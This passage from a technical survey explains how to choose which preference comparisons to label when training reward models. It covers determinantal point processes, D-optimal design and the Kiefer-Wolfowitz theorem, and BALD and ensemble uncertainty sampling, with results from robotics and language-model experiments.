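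|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2,340 | 1 | 2,340 | 1 | 2,340 |
| A and C | 60 | 16 | 960 | 0.5 | 30 |
| B and C | 39 | 16 | 624 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

On the raw vectors, a sampled pair contains the odd prompt 40% of the time, and the most probable pair always contains it. The odd prompt has this advantage because its vector is long, and length works like a quality score in a linear kernel.

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the advantage. A sampled pair now contains C only 2% of the time and covers both A and B 98% of the time. The most probable pair is one everyday question and one coding question. Random sampling includes C equally often, but it covers both A and B only 47% of the time because about half of all random pairs have both prompts at the same point. So in this pool, the DPP avoids duplicates without selecting the odd prompt more often than random sampling does.

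Other kernels give different results. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the raw vectors, a sampled pair contains C about 5% of the time. The most probable pair still always contains C, because C is so far from both groups that its similarity to them is almost zero, while A and B are slightly similar to each other. A developer who uses the greedy algorithm to save time may therefore get a larger share of unusual prompts than a random draw from the same DPP would give.

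With a linear kernel, the most probable set is also closely related to the one that D-optimal design would choose.

### Learning reward functions for simulated robots

The most thorough test of DPPs on preference comparisons comes from robotics. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed several quick rules for choosing batches of comparisons in 2018, and the 2019 paper added the DPP. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh later tested the DPP against a wider set of methods in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

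In that experiment, a simulated user compares two robot movements and prefers the one with the higher reward. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-made features, such as a car's speed and its distance from another vehicle. The algorithm is given the features and has to estimate the weights. The five tasks, each with three to six features, are a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a robot tossing an object into a basket, a lunar lander and a swimming robot.

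For each task, the researchers generated 500,000 candidate comparisons from random movements. Before every batch, they scored each comparison by how much they expected its answer to reduce uncertainty about the weights. They kept the 200 highest-scoring comparisons and chose ten of them. The DPP used these scores as quality and measured similarity between comparisons with a Gaussian kernel, representing each comparison by the difference between its two movements' features.

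They repeated this for 100 randomly generated reward functions per task. The simulated users answered 60 comparisons each, or 90 for the lunar lander, and never made a mistake. The researchers then measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. Overall, the methods ranked as follows:

1. The greedy approximation to the DPP's mode.
2. Successive elimination, which finds the two most similar comparisons, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.
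3. Simulated annealing, a general search method, applied directly to the information in the whole batch.
4. Clustering the comparisons on the outer boundary and taking the medoid of each cluster.
5. Clustering all 200 comparisons and taking the medoids.
6. Taking the ten comparisons with the highest scores.

The DPP significantly outperformed every other method in four of the five tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, the task with the most features, where successive elimination did best.

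Taking the ten highest scores came last overall, which is good evidence that redundancy within a batch is a problem. The DPP's win over simulated annealing is weaker evidence, because the researchers stopped the annealing after the time that the slowest batch rule needed, and a longer search might have found better batches. The order of the simpler rules isn't settled, since the boundary method ranked fourth here but had come first in the simulations for *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

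Learning was also much faster with the DPP than with random selection. However, the random comparisons came from all 500,000 candidates, while the DPP chose from the 200 most informative, so filtering for informativeness may account for much of the gap. Testing the DPP against the ten highest-scoring comparisons isolates the effect of diversity better because both methods used the same scores. That test shows that diversity improves a batch of informative comparisons, but not that diversity alone beats random sampling.

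Selecting in batches also saved a lot of computing time. Every batch rule took less than four seconds per comparison, while designing comparisons one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds in the four tasks where it was feasible.

The 2019 experiments had given similar results. Bıyık and colleagues used four simulated systems with 100,000 candidate comparisons each, and tuned $\gamma$ on a separate set of 100 reward functions. After 30 comparisons, the DPP significantly outperformed all four of the 2018 rules in every system, except that it tied with successive elimination in the simplest one. In the driving task, they set $\gamma$ to zero, so the DPP ignored any remaining differences in informativeness. Spreading out the choices was enough once the filter had removed the uninformative comparisons.

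They also proved that the DPP rule would eventually rule out nearly as many wrong weights as the best one-at-a-time strategy. But with batches of ten, the theorem guarantees 90% of that strategy's result only after 23 times as many comparisons. The proof counts only the first comparison in each batch, the most informative one, so it is not evidence that diversity helps.

A classification experiment in the same paper tested diversity on its own. The pool had 1,000 points in two dimensions, and a point's class depended on whether it lay between two wavy lines. With 150 labels, selecting points with a DPP that gave every point the same quality led to significantly higher accuracy than random sampling over 100 runs. Adding uncertainty scores improved accuracy further. The version with uncertainty scores was also among the best methods on four of six real datasets, in a comparison that included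 greedy k-center, though no method was best on all six.

These results may not carry over to language models. The robot features contained everything that affected the reward, so movements with similar features were similar in the ways that mattered. A language model's embedding has thousands of dimensions, and many may be irrelevant to which response people prefer. The rule for setting $\sigma$ would also need to change. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh based it on the distances between random points in a cube with one dimension per feature. In 4,096 dimensions, that rule gives a $\sigma$ of about 26, and any two embeddings of length 1 would then have a similarity above 0.99.

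Using error-free users also gave diverse batches an advantage, because there were no mistakes for extra labels on near-copies to average out. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh did recruit ten people to answer 150 comparisons in each of two tasks, and the learned rewards looked sensible. But that study used successive elimination instead of the DPP, and didn't compare it with random sampling.

### Selecting data for language models

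Nobody seems to have published a test of DPPs for choosing unlabelled prompts to train a language reward model. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) presents DPPs as one way to choose prompts for annotators to answer, but for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from written answers. The measured results for DPPs come from related problems.

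Wang and colleagues also studied learning from written answers, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 of 50,000 examples from each of two datasets: Alpaca, which contains many similar examples, and the more varied UltraChat. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's.

| Training examples | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
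| All 50,000 | 21 | 64 |
| Random | 18 | 57 |
| DPP on embeddings of the instructions | 20 | 58 |
| DPP on Llama embeddings | 21 | 53 |
| DPP on gradients, scaled to unit length | 26 | 58 |
| DPP on raw gradients | 8 | 54 |
| Longest answers | 39 | 64 |

A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's weights. Gradients gave the best DPP result on Alpaca, but only after Wang and colleagues scaled them to unit length. With raw gradients, the trained model's answers averaged 34 tokens, compared with 90 after random selection. But computing these gradients requires a written answer, so a developer couldn't use them to decide which prompts to send to annotators. The DPP on instruction embeddings is the closest test of choosing prompts for annotation, and it gained only two points on Alpaca and one on UltraChat. Choosing the longest answers did far better than any of these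 DPPs, largely because GPT-4 favours long answers, so a difference of a point or two doesn't mean much.

Wang and colleagues also measured how varied a whole dataset is by comparing its log determinant, per example, with that of random points on a sphere. Across nine instruction datasets, the further a dataset fell below the random points, the worse models trained on it tended to perform (correlation −0.85). This measure could help a developer judge in advance whether diversity-based selection is worth the effort. Preference datasets were more varied overall than instruction datasets by the same measure. For varied datasets, Wang and colleagues suggest that removing duplicates and then sampling at random may be adequate.

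*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used the greedy algorithm for another selection problem, choosing reference questions for estimating how confident a model is. The improvement over uniform random sampling was again slight.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, reported much larger gains on preference data. They started with 259,000 labelled pairs about safety and represented each pair by the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. They converted these differences into features, then selected pairs with a greedy rule that combined a Gaussian-kernel determinant with a small bonus for quality. They defined quality as the length of the feature vector. Selection took less than 24 minutes, including computing the embeddings. They then trained language models with DPO and measured the average share of jailbreak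 attacks that failed.

For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results in percent were:

| Selection | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| k-means clustering | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Quality only | 90.8 | 96.1 |
| Quality and determinant | 95.6 | 96.6 |

Training on all the pairs gave 97.7%. The determinant added almost five points to the quality-only result with 10,000 pairs, but only half a point with 30,000. Its apparent benefit also depends on which quality-only rule it is compared with. The rule in the table balanced two scores. In another test with 30,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by feature length alone, and the success rate of one type of attack rose from 2.9% to 21.4%.

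They note that the preferred and rejected responses in safety data usually differ sharply, so the method may not work as well elsewhere. It also selects pairs that already have labels, so it saves training time but not annotation costs. A version for unlabelled pairs looks feasible, because most of the features are based on squared values that don't change when the two responses are swapped.

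## D-optimal design: choosing the comparisons that best determine a linear reward

K-center and DPPs select varied items on the assumption that labeling such items improves a reward model more. Statisticians who design experiments instead calculate how precisely a set of labels would determine the model's weights, then choose the set that determines them best. For a linear reward model, this calculation has a simple form and leads to varied batches without a separate definition of variety.

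### The information in one verdict

The last layer of a reward model computes $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of features. For a comparison between two responses, write $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ for the difference between their features. Let $t$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $t=1$ has probability $p=\sigma(\eta^\top z)$, so the log-likelihood of the verdict is

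$$t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to the weights is $(t-p)z$. If this is always close to zero, the verdict barely distinguishes the true weights from similar ones. At the true weights the derivative averages to zero, so its typical size shows up in its variance, which is called the Fisher information. The variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathcal I(z)=p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

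The information from independent verdicts adds up, so a batch's information matrix is the sum of these matrices. With many labels, the inverse of the sum is approximately the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights.

The matrix $zz^\top$ records which features the two responses differ in and by how much, so a comparison gives no information about a feature that both responses share. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the responses have equal rewards, 0.20 when the rewards differ by 1 point and 0.05 when they differ by 3. Predictable verdicts therefore add little information. Shen and colleagues compare them to the result of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

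The ideal comparison is between responses that differ a lot in their features but still earn similar rewards. If two responses are nearly identical, $z$ is close to zero, so comparing them gives almost no information even if they tie. If the direction of $z$ is fixed and only its length can vary, the information peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

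The prompt enters only through $z$, so a thousand prompts on a thousand topics would provide information about a single direction if the two responses to each prompt differed only in length. Selecting comparisons for information therefore spreads labels over the ways responses differ, but not necessarily over topics.

### D-, A- and G-optimality

The information in a batch is a matrix, so ranking batches requires turning it into a number. Write $\mathcal I$ for the total information. The usual choices are:

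- **D-optimality** maximizes the determinant of $\mathcal I$. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det\mathcal I}$, so this makes the ellipsoid as small as possible.
- **A-optimality** minimizes the trace of $\mathcal I^{-1}$, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.
- **G-optimality** minimizes the largest value of $z^\top\mathcal I^{-1}z$ over the pool, which is the variance of the predicted reward difference for the worst-predicted comparison.

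D-optimality and A-optimality can disagree. Suppose one batch provides 100 units of information about the first of two weights and 1 unit about the second, while another provides 9 units about each. The determinants are 100 and 81, so D-optimality favours the lopsided batch. The variances sum to 1.01 and 0.22, so A-optimality favours the balanced batch.

Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality because it avoids inverting a large matrix and doesn't require a list of the predictions that matter. Another advantage is that stretching or rotating the feature space doesn't change which batch is best. Stretching can change the batch that k-center picks, because multiplying one coordinate by ten changes the distances between points.

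The disagreement between D- and G-optimality disappears when a developer can divide the budget freely. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of labels that goes to comparison $i$, ignore $p(1-p)$ for now, and define

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i\pi_i\,z_iz_i^\top$$

The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, from 1960, states that the following are equivalent in $d$ dimensions:

- $\pi$ maximizes $\log\det V(\pi)$.
- $\pi$ minimizes the largest prediction variance, $\max_i z_i^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z_i$.
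- That largest variance equals $d$.

The main step of the proof uses the derivative of $\log\det V(\pi)$ with respect to $\pi_i$, which is the prediction variance $z_i^\top V(\pi)^{-1}z_i$. The average of these variances, weighted by the shares $\pi_i$, is always $d$, so the largest is at least $d$. If some comparison had a variance above $d$, moving labels to it would increase the determinant, so no variance exceeds $d$ at the maximum.

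The theorem shows that the same design is best for learning the weights as a whole and for avoiding a badly predicted comparison. There is always an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons, however large the pool is. This limit is 2,080 comparisons for 64 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compute the design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm:

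1. Start with some division of the labels, such as equal shares.
2. Find the comparison with the largest prediction variance.
3. Move labels towards that comparison, by the amount that increases the determinant most.
4. Repeat until the largest variance is close to $d$.

Like farthest-first traversal, this method repeatedly picks the item that the current design covers worst, but it measures coverage by how poorly the design predicts the item rather than by how far away the item is.

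### The odd prompt again

The toy pool has everyday questions at A = (1, 0), coding questions at B = (0, 1) and one odd prompt at C = (4, 4). Suppose these vectors are the feature differences $z$ and annotators can label the same item repeatedly. The D-optimal design then gives 49% of the labels to C and 25% to each of A and B. The prediction variance is 2 at all three points, as the theorem requires. C gets so many labels because its vector is 5.7 times as long as the others, so a label on C carries 32 times as much information.

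If we scale every vector to length 1, A and B get half the labels each and C gets none. The prediction variance at C is still 2, because a linear model can compute the reward at C from the rewards at A and B. K-center has no such model, so it treats a distant prompt as uncovered even if the reward model could predict its reward well.

Restoring the factor $p(1-p)$ changes the best design for the raw vectors. If the true weights are (1, 1), the reward difference at C is 8, so annotators would almost always agree and C gets no labels. If the weights are (1, −1), C is an exact tie and again gets 49% of the labels. So the best design depends on the weights that the labels are meant to estimate. Han, Goyal and Ma note in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) that this is a known difficulty with the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can either estimate $p$ with the current reward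 model, which requires some labels to start with, or leave the factor out and select all the comparisons in advance.

### The same objective as a DPP

With fewer labels than features, the determinant of the information matrix is zero for every batch. The standard remedy is to add a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights are probably not very large. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $z$ of the $k$ selected comparisons. Dividing by $\lambda$ doesn't affect which batch is best, and a standard identity then gives

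$$\det\!\Big(I_d+\tfrac1\lambda Z^\top Z\Big)=\det\!\Big(I_k+\tfrac1\lambda ZZ^\top\Big)$$

The matrix on the left has one row per feature, and its determinant measures how well the batch determines the weights. The matrix on the right has one row per selected comparison, and its entries are computed from inner products between comparisons. A DPP whose kernel is the identity plus $1/\lambda$ times these inner products assigns this determinant to the batch, so the regularized D-optimal batch is the mode of that DPP. Multiplying each $z$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ includes the $p(1-p)$ term, and the multiplier then acts as a quality score.

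The added identity matrix makes this DPP more tolerant of near-copies. Let $a=\lVert z\rVert^2/\lambda$, which measures the information in a label relative to the prior. Two identical comparisons have a determinant of $1+2a$ instead of zero, while two unrelated ones have $(1+a)^2$. For $a=1$ these are 3 and 4, so a second label on the same comparison is nearly as good as a new one. For $a=100$ they are 201 and 10,201, so a new comparison is much better. Regularization also improves the guarantee for the greedy algorithm, whose batch has a log-determinant at least 63% of the largest possible.

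The identity explains why DPPs could help a reward model, but this explanation applies only to this kernel. A Gaussian kernel on prompt embeddings also produces varied batches, but its determinant doesn't measure information about the weights of a linear reward.

### What the guarantees promise

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, come closest to a theory of choosing prompts. They choose among questions that each have $K$ candidate answers, and an annotator ranks all the answers to each chosen question. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to such lists, then sample questions in the proportions given by the resulting design. They leave out the factor $p(1-p)$, so the design can be computed without labels.

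Mukherjee and colleagues prove that with $n$ labelled questions, the largest squared prediction error shrinks in proportion to $d^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of questions in the pool. Uniform random sampling has no such guarantee, and they give an example in which only one question out of $L$ provides information about a certain feature. In a pool of 2,000 questions, 1,000 random draws with replacement would miss that question 61% of the time. The D-optimal design would assign half of the labels to it. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the feature matters later. The guarantee doesn't account for this because it concerns the worst-predicted question, however rare. They leave average error to future work.

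They also tested the method on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dialogue data, with two answers each. They compressed the question and answer embeddings to six dimensions each and used the 36 products of a question coordinate and an answer coordinate as features. D-optimal design needed 300 labels to reach the ranking error that the best baselines, including uniform sampling, reached with 1,000. On Nectar, a dataset with several answers per question, it needed 150 rankings of five answers, while the closest baseline needed 500.

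These savings are large, but the test was favourable to the design. The simulated annotators followed a linear reward on the same features that the learner used, so the learner's model had exactly the right form. The evaluation also used the questions in the pool instead of new ones. The design also beat a clustering method, but on the Anthropic data that method drew from only six cluster centres, and six comparisons cannot determine 36 weights. Mukherjee and colleagues list learning reward models for language models as future work.

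Scheid and colleagues measure regret, the reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool when the learned reward chooses the answer. They assume the reward is linear in known features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1. After $T\ge d^2$ labels, the expected regret of their design is at most proportional to $d/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that, for some pools, every selection method has regret of at least a smaller constant times $d/\sqrt T$. Choosing all the comparisons before seeing any labels therefore does little to slow the fall in worst-case regret.

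The bound's large constants make it much less useful as a guarantee. Regret can't exceed 2 in this setting, but with 64 features the upper bound falls below 2 only after more than 13 million labels. Scheid and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear how the method performs with a realistic number of labels.

The theory also doesn't imply that random sampling is usually bad, because a uniform sample is close to D-optimal when the feature differences in a pool already point in all directions about equally often. Mukherjee and colleagues mention this as a reason uniform sampling is often competitive on real data.

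Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a small regret when prompts arrive one at a time and the developer has to choose a comparison for each before seeing the next. The early prompts may all involve one feature and the last prompt another, for which there are no labels. The guarantees of small regret depend on having the whole pool of prompts in advance.

### Applying the method to a neural reward model

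A neural reward model is linear in the outputs of its last hidden layer, though not in its inputs. Shen and colleagues therefore treat those outputs as fixed features, use the current model to calculate $z$ and $p$ for each candidate comparison, and select a batch by D-optimality. After buying the labels, they retrain all the layers, which changes the features for the next round. Sener and Savarese similarly measured k-center distances in a network's last layer.

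This shortcut ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers and can only be as good as the features those layers produce. After the first few hundred labels, the features may not yet separate good responses from bad ones. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for deep reward models. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method succeeds because embeddings from large language models are already close to linear features for reward.

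Their experiment is the broadest test of D-optimal design on language reward models. They compared eight methods:

- D-optimal design, with $p$ estimated by the current model.
- A "past-aware" version that adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant.
- The determinant without $p(1-p)$.
- Entropy sampling, which picks the comparisons closest to a predicted tie.
- Picking the largest predicted reward differences.
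- BatchBALD, a Bayesian method that looks for batches whose labels would reveal most about the model.
- A core-set method for logistic regression.
- Random sampling.

They used responses from two Gemma models (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets supplied 40,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for testing. The new reward model had three hidden layers of 64 units. They generated 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how well the new model ranked them. They also measured how good its top choice was according to the existing reward model that stood in for the annotators.

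Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other methods, and their results varied less across five repetitions. The ranking held for batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and doubling the number of candidate prompts or the width of the hidden layers barely changed it.

Random sampling also contributed to the result, however, because it chose the 500 prompts in each round. The experiment is good evidence for choosing comparisons by D-optimality once the prompts are varied. It doesn't test whether D-optimality would beat random sampling at picking each round's 500 prompts from the 40,000.

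The way they approximated the determinant also matters. Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so they imagined labelling every candidate and calculated how much the determinant would change if each one counted slightly less. They then took the candidates with the largest effects. Each candidate's score is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,z^\top \mathcal I_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\,z$$

where $\mathcal I_{\text{pool}}$ is the information from all the candidates together. The score is low for a comparison with many near-copies in the pool, but it doesn't fall when one of those copies enters the batch. In the toy pool with vectors of length 1 and equal $p$, a coding question scores 0.025, the odd prompt 0.021 and an everyday question 0.017. The top ten would all be coding questions, whereas an exact D-optimal batch would contain five coding and five everyday questions.

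Shen and colleagues also describe drawing comparisons at random in proportion to these scores, which would divide the batch almost equally between A and B. Taking the top scores may be one reason D-optimal design did better with small batches in their experiment. It also means the results probably understate what could be achieved by a method that accounts for redundancy within the batch.

Comparing D-optimal design with and without $p(1-p)$ isolates the value of that factor. Including it helped here, but Mukherjee and colleagues saw no benefit from a more adaptive design when each question had two answers. Their theory limits reward differences to 2 points, which keeps $p(1-p)$ between 0.10 and 0.25. A neural reward model can produce much larger differences, so $p(1-p)$ can vary more and have a greater effect on the choice of comparisons.

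Shen and colleagues compared the rules in a small experiment where the responses were points in a plane and the reward had two peaks. Each method chose 200 comparisons per round. Entropy sampling compared points with similar rewards. The determinant rule without $p(1-p)$ compared varied points, often with very different rewards. D-optimal design also chose varied points, and it often compared several of them with the same anchor point, using many such anchors.

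### Comparisons across prompts

Shen and colleagues repeated their main experiment with comparisons between responses to different prompts. This raised the number of possible comparisons to many millions, although the methods still chose from a random 20,000. Both versions of D-optimal design again outperformed the other methods. In most cases, every method also produced a better reward model from the same number of labels than it had with comparisons within prompts.

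Entropy sampling improved the most, and the Fisher information may explain why. Responses to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar texts, so $z$ is small. Responses to unrelated prompts can have equal rewards and still differ in many features, so the near-ties that entropy sampling selects are much more informative across prompts than within one.

A reward model supplied the labels, as in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, so the gain may not hold with human annotators. Shen and colleagues argue that people could compare answers to similar prompts, since changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should rarely change which responses are helpful. They concede that rewards may vary so abruptly between prompts that labels on one don't help with another.

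### Does a wide interval matter if its sign is clear?

Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D- and G-optimality are the wrong objectives. Both criteria favor comparisons that narrow the uncertainty interval around each predicted reward difference, wherever the interval lies. But a reward model only needs the sign of the difference to rank two responses correctly. An interval from 1 to 5 is enough to conclude that the first response is better, while a narrower interval from −0.5 to 0.5 leaves the ranking uncertain.

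In their main example, each of $d$ comparisons involves a different feature. The true reward difference is a small number $\varepsilon$ in one comparison and 1 in the rest. Determining the sign of the small difference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. A G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ in total. A method that stops labelling a comparison once its sign is clear needs only about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

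Adaptive versions of optimal design include the factor $p(1-p)$, which favours close comparisons, but it doesn't help in this example. The information matrix is diagonal, so its determinant is the product of $n_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$ over all comparisons, where $n_i$ is the number of labels on comparison $i$. For a fixed total number of labels, the product is largest when all the $n_i$ are equal, whatever the probabilities are. The adaptive G-optimal method that Zhao and Jun analyse even gives the near-tie slightly fewer labels than the others, because each label there narrows the interval more.

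*Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) describes another kind of adaptive rule, which chooses the comparison with the largest expected increase in the log-determinant. The increase depends on the annotator's verdict, so the rule averages over the possible verdicts. It still targets total uncertainty rather than the sign of each difference.

A stronger reply is that when two responses are nearly tied, knowing which is better may matter little. At a reward difference of 0.1, about 52 or 53 people in 100 prefer the better response, so choosing the other one does little harm. The regret that Scheid and colleagues use would count this mistake as a loss of only 0.1. Zhao and Jun answer that such measures check only whether the model finds the best response, and a model that does so may still rank the rest badly. In reinforcement learning, the size of reward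 differences also affects how the policy changes, so narrow intervals are useful there even when the signs are already clear.

Zhao and Jun's practical rule labels the comparison with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute predicted reward difference. It therefore favours comparisons with high uncertainty, which optimal design aims to reduce, and a small predicted difference. They tested it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using the original human labels and a linear reward on fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They labelled 50 comparisons at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule did best overall. D-optimal design was accurate early on but then improved slowly. Choosing the smallest predicted reward differences, a method closely related to entropy sampling, started slowly but eventually came close to the new rule.

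The stall may occur because D-optimal design keeps refining predictions whose signs are already clear, while the remaining errors depend on close comparisons. They raise this objection themselves, but they attribute the stall to the design making no use of the labels it collects. That seems a weaker explanation, and it can't be complete, because their formula for the design includes $p(1-p)$ as estimated from those labels.

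The advantage was less clear when the reward models were used to choose the best of eight responses to new prompts. The new rule's choices scored higher than every baseline's under two larger reward models, but the gain over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals included zero. This fits the reply that mistakes on near-ties do little harm.

Labeling only the comparisons with the smallest predicted reward differences can also perform badly. Zhao and Jun tested this method on an artificial pool of 100 comparisons with 15 features, in which the 40 hardest comparisons had short vectors and shared one direction apart from the true reward. The method concentrated its labels on those 40 and neglected other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled the signs of far fewer comparisons than the other methods, including D-optimal design.

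Han and colleagues instead choose comparisons to improve the language model after training. Their criterion uses a trace, as A-optimality does, but it measures how well the labels determine the weights that matter to the final policy. They generate many responses to each prompt, then choose which pairs to label across all the prompts at once, before seeing any labels. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, this made better use of labels than common ways of choosing pairs. They trained the policies with DPO, so the results don't show whether the same comparisons would produce a better separate reward model.

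## Choosing where the reward model is uncertain, alone and combined with diversity

Uncertainty sampling works with any reward model, whereas D-optimal design assumes a linear one. The argument for uncertainty sampling is that a label the model can already predict adds little information.

The training loss makes the update from each label proportional to the gap between the verdict, which is 1 or 0, and the probability $p$ that the model gave the first response of winning. If the model's probabilities are right, the average size of this gap is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99. A developer who labels predictable comparisons therefore spends the full labeling effort on very small corrections. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one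 person more than four years of full-time work.

The argument holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Labels are most valuable where the model is confident and wrong, and a rule that selects for low confidence will skip those comparisons.

### Doubt that labels can remove

The usual measure of uncertainty is the predictive entropy of the verdict:

$$h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy peaks at 0.69 when $p=0.5$ and falls to zero as the prediction approaches certainty. Entropy sampling labels the comparisons with the highest entropy, which have the smallest predicted reward differences. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also treats near-ties as the informative comparisons, but its rule also depends on how sure the model is that they are ties.

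A reward model's prediction can be near 50% for two reasons. It may be comparing two equally good poems, which would split readers evenly however many the developer asked. Or it may not have been trained on any questions about Portuguese tax law, in which case a few labels could resolve the uncertainty. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty is worth paying to reduce, but predictive entropy combines the two.

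*Bayesian* active learning separates them by considering many possible settings of the model's weights $\theta$, each weighted by how plausible it is given the labels so far. The value of a new label is the amount by which it is expected to narrow this distribution. In *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021), the objective appears as the expected fall in the entropy of the weights:

$$H[\theta]-\mathbb E_{t}\,H[\theta\mid t]$$

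Here $t$ is the verdict, and both terms are conditional on the existing labels. Computing this directly would mean retraining the model for each possible verdict on each candidate, then measuring the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights. Fortunately, the expression is the mutual information between the weights and the verdict, which is symmetric. Both ways of writing it equal $H[\theta]+H[t]-H[\theta,t]$, so the developer can swap the roles of $\theta$ and $t$:

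$$H[t]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\,H[t\mid\theta]\;=\;h\big(\mathbb E_\theta\,p_\theta\big)-\mathbb E_\theta\,h(p_\theta)$$

This version needs only the predictions $p_\theta$ for a single yes-or-no verdict. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because the score is high where plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions.

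Suppose that half of the plausible models make one prediction and half make another:

| Predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the models | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Half 0.5, half 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Entropy sampling gives the top two rows the same score, although the reward model would learn nothing from a label in one case and a lot in the other. It also ranks the pure coin flip above the third row, where a label would be of some use.

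For a linear reward model, BALD is closely related to D-optimal design. If the plausible models nearly agree, the information gain is approximately the variance of their predictions divided by $2p(1-p)$. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the weights and $z$ for the difference between the two responses' features. The gain then works out to

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,z^\top\Sigma z$$

To the same approximation, this is half of what the comparison would add to the log-determinant of the information matrix, so the two methods rank single comparisons in almost the same way. But BALD scores each comparison as if it were the only one the developer would label, so its highest-scoring batch can consist of fifty rewordings of one question. BatchBALD, one of the methods Shen and colleagues compared, scores the batch jointly, which takes much more computation.

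### Estimating disagreement with an ensemble

Developers can't average over every plausible setting of a large network's weights, so they train an ensemble of reward models and treat each one as a sample of the weights. The models start from different random weights and often learn from different random subsets of the labels. They should agree where the labels determine the answer, and how much they disagree elsewhere should show how uncertain the answer still is. To estimate BALD, the developer replaces the averages over $\theta$ with averages over the models.

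Training several full-sized networks takes a lot of compute, so recent methods usually share most of the computation. Melikidze and colleagues keep one pretrained language model frozen and train a set of small networks on its final-layer vectors. They use the average output as the reward and the standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty. This standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree about a single response's score, whereas BALD measures how much they disagree about which response is better. Two networks can disagree about the score of every response to a prompt and still agree on which response is better.

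Gleave and Irving tested whether ensembles help choose what to label for language reward models. Their training data was 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, from an earlier OpenAI project. Each member of the ensemble was a 417-million-parameter language model with a new final layer. They fine-tuned the entire network, randomly giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 so that the members trained on different data.

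To choose a label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one of them, repeating this until they had 4,096 labels. They compared random selection with three rules:

- **Uncertainty** picks the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- **Variance** picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities differ most.
- **Thompson sampling** picks a member at random, then the item to which that member gives the highest reward.

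None of the rules significantly outperformed random selection over five runs. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate test set of news summaries.

The uncertainty rule failed even though the model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions came true about 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving suspect that the rule mostly found comparisons on which people disagree, since the amount of noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty.

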